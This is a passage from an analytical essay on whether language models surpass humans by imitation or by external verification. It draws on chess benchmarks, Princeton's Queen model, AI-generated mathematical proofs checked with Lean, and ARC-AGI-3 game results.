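*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), a Google DeepMind post, reports a large improvement in chess between the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 generations. On the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 345 and Gemini 3 Pro has 1,963 at high effort. The improvement could have come from better text prediction, reinforcement learning on other kinds of reasoning, or practice at chess itself, but we can't tell from the ratings which.

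GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is the table's best evidence about imitation. It outputs its next move directly, without reasoning in words, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an estimate that its rating is about 1,700. On the leaderboard, it is about level with Maia-1100 and ahead of o3 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The chat model GPT-3.5-turbo is rated −500 (the scale has no lower limit). Predicting text can evidently teach a general-purpose model to play reasonable chess, and a different format or later training can hide the skill. But OpenAI may have trained this model on unusually many games, and it still plays far below the level of the best players on record.

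The models also differ most when written records offer little help. *Game Arena* (2026) used Stockfish to analyze chess games between ten leading models and found that the models differed mainly after the opening. All ten favored the same opening, the Sicilian Defense. Books and databases cover openings in great detail, but most later positions are new.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) also avoids familiar positions. It uses 100 positions generated by a program, each with a single best move. The two best of five human players found 75 percent of the best moves in a sample of 20 positions, while no leading model had reached 40 percent on the full set by December 2025. The sample was slightly harder than the full set, so it didn't inflate the players' scores. However, the models' figure is now a year old, and several models in the table have come out since.

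### A language model with a chess engine inside

Queen, the Princeton model, is almost as strong as the median grandmaster and explains its moves in English. It has about 4 billion parameters. A 240-million-parameter network from Leela Chess Zero processes the board, and connecting layers let SmolLM3, a small language model with almost no training in chess, use Leela's internal representation of the position while it writes.

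The researchers first trained the connection with questions that a program could check, such as which pieces attack a given square. They then had the model imitate about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol, after discarding those that recommended an illegal or bad move. This gave it a rating of 1,782. Seven rounds of further training followed:

1. A program collected about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish.
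2. The model wrote an explanation of each position, naming three promising moves. If Stockfish judged all three to be mistakes, its own best move replaced the worst of them.
3. The model analyzed the positions after each of the three moves. If it recommended a mistake in one of them, the process started again from that position.
4. Another language model combined the three analyses into one explanation of the original position.
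5. The program discarded the new explanation if Stockfish preferred the model's original line of play. The model then trained to imitate the explanations that remained.

The method resembles AlphaGo Zero's, with written analysis in place of the tree search. Over seven rounds, Queen's rating went from 1,782 to 2,024, 2,187, 2,346, 2,539, 2,434, 2,559 and 2,697. The drop in the fifth round is within the margin of error.

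Much of this strength comes from Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Leela's network alone is rated 2,987, which is 290 points above Queen, the model that contains it. The article also reports that Queen's rating falls by 2,183 points without Leela, but that figure compares the finished model with a version from before the seven rounds. At that earlier stage, the ratings were 1,782 with Leela and 514 without it.

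Even the 514 rating is only nominal, because that version lost all 32 games, and a player rated 1,400 would do the same about 70 percent of the time. Puzzles give a clearer comparison. The early model avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9 percent of them with Leela's network and 9.7 percent without it. But when the researchers kept the network and left out the training on board questions, the figure fell to 1.3 percent.

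Bhaskar and colleagues argue that Queen doesn't simply copy Leela, because the two chose different moves in 538 of 1,000 test positions. But each of these positions had at least five moves of nearly equal value, so a slightly inaccurate copy would also often choose a different move.

Stockfish's contribution is harder to measure because no version of Queen was trained without it. It supplied missing moves, picked out the positions worth training on and rejected explanations with worse moves. The researchers also tried replacing Sol's explanations at the start with template sentences built from Stockfish's analysis. That version began at 2,115 instead of 1,782 and was still 151 points ahead after three rounds. Stockfish may also have inflated the final rating, because it supplied four of the eight test opponents and Queen had practiced against it in every round.

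Queen shows that a language model can learn to put an engine's judgment into words and play well by doing so. But Queen's knowledge of good moves came largely from Stockfish and from Leela, which learned from the results of games. So Queen supports the case for an external measure of success more than the case for imitating people.

### Mathematical results that no person had

General-purpose models are amateurs at chess, but in 2026 they solved mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades.

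In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

The second result concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4. With that exponent, doubling a very large n multiplies the number of steps by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. Andreas Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and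 Not 2* that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the proof constructs "exotic" spheres, which can be matched continuously but not smoothly with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere.

All three results meet the most demanding standard for going beyond the training data, because nobody whose writing was in that data knew the answer. The first two also contradict what leading mathematicians had written, so a model that could only repeat expert opinion would have agreed with Erdős and guessed 2 for the exponent.

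It is unclear whether imitation achieved this. The losses OpenAI has published don't show what rewards its models received later. The proof checker Lean confirmed the exponent and the main result about spheres, while people checked the unit distance proof. These checks establish that the finished results are correct, but not whether Lean was also used in the training or the search.

A proof checker such as Lean adds nothing to a model's ability if it only certifies a finished proof. If the model writes thousands of attempts and Lean picks out the valid one, Lean has helped find the proof, even if the model was never trained on the results. If Lean also supplied rewards during training, as it did for AlphaProof, the model had the same kind of external measure of success as a game engine. The three proofs are therefore strong evidence that language models can surpass people, but only weak evidence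 about whether they need a checker to do so.

### Where nobody can check the answer

Queen allows a small comparison within one model between checked and unchecked work. Stockfish checked the moves in all seven rounds, but no program checked the chess ideas in the prose, such as a claim that a move creates a fork. The finished model avoided a mistake on its first move in 91.6 percent of tactical puzzles, compared with 82.5 percent for Gemini and 81.9 percent for Sol. But it scored below both on the accuracy and use of chess concepts, with 2.76 out of 5 to Gemini's 3.30 and Sol's 3.61.

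Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that an idea the model invents in one round can become training material for the next. That would explain the pattern, but Queen's language model is also tiny by commercial standards, and its size alone would probably make its explanations worse. The scores are doubtful too, because GPT-5.6-Sol judged the explanations, including its own, and gave its own the highest mark. Novaknown points out that no human chess players assessed the explanations.

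Literary writing has no simple test of quality that a program could run. Readers can say which of two stories they prefer, but the result depends on the readers, and a story that wins a quick comparison may not be memorable. With long-range judgment, people can eventually see whether a ten-year plan was wise, but waiting ten years for each reward is impractical in training, and luck affects the outcome. In both cases, developers have to fall back on ratings or learned judges.

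The clearest superhuman results of 2026 are in subjects where a proof can show that a result is correct, as Silver and Sutton's argument would predict. But the same pattern could appear simply because progress is easier to measure in those subjects. Anyone can compare a new exponent for matrix multiplication with the old one. If models had improved just as much at writing novels, critics might argue for years about whether they had improved at all.

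Data and investment also differ between subjects. Mathematics has many exercises with known answers, and a program can generate more. Companies have put much effort into mathematics and code, where success is easy to demonstrate, and code is also easy to sell. Some of the progress in these subjects may come from that effort, and might have been slower in a checkable subject that attracted little interest.

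Performance can change quickly on tests with a clear score, such as new games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose mechanics players must work out as they play. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test came out in 2026, and that GPT-6 Astra later reached 99.9 percent with an OpenAI program that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels it completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once leading models understand a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people. In a complex board game that Epoch AI uses as a test, early models hardly improved with practice. Since GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best person.

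Chess is the best evidence that being able to check a model's output isn't enough for it to surpass people. The rules of chess are as exact as Lean's, and engines can grade every move, yet the leading general-purpose models still play like strong amateurs. Chess is probably not too hard for a language model to learn. Liu and colleagues raised the rating of a model with 8 billion parameters from 1,335 to 1,612 by training it to imitate chess discussions and selected games, then to 1,776 by reinforcement learning with Stockfish as the verifier. Companies could presumably do much more with their largest models, but they have little reason to when a free engine already beats everyone.
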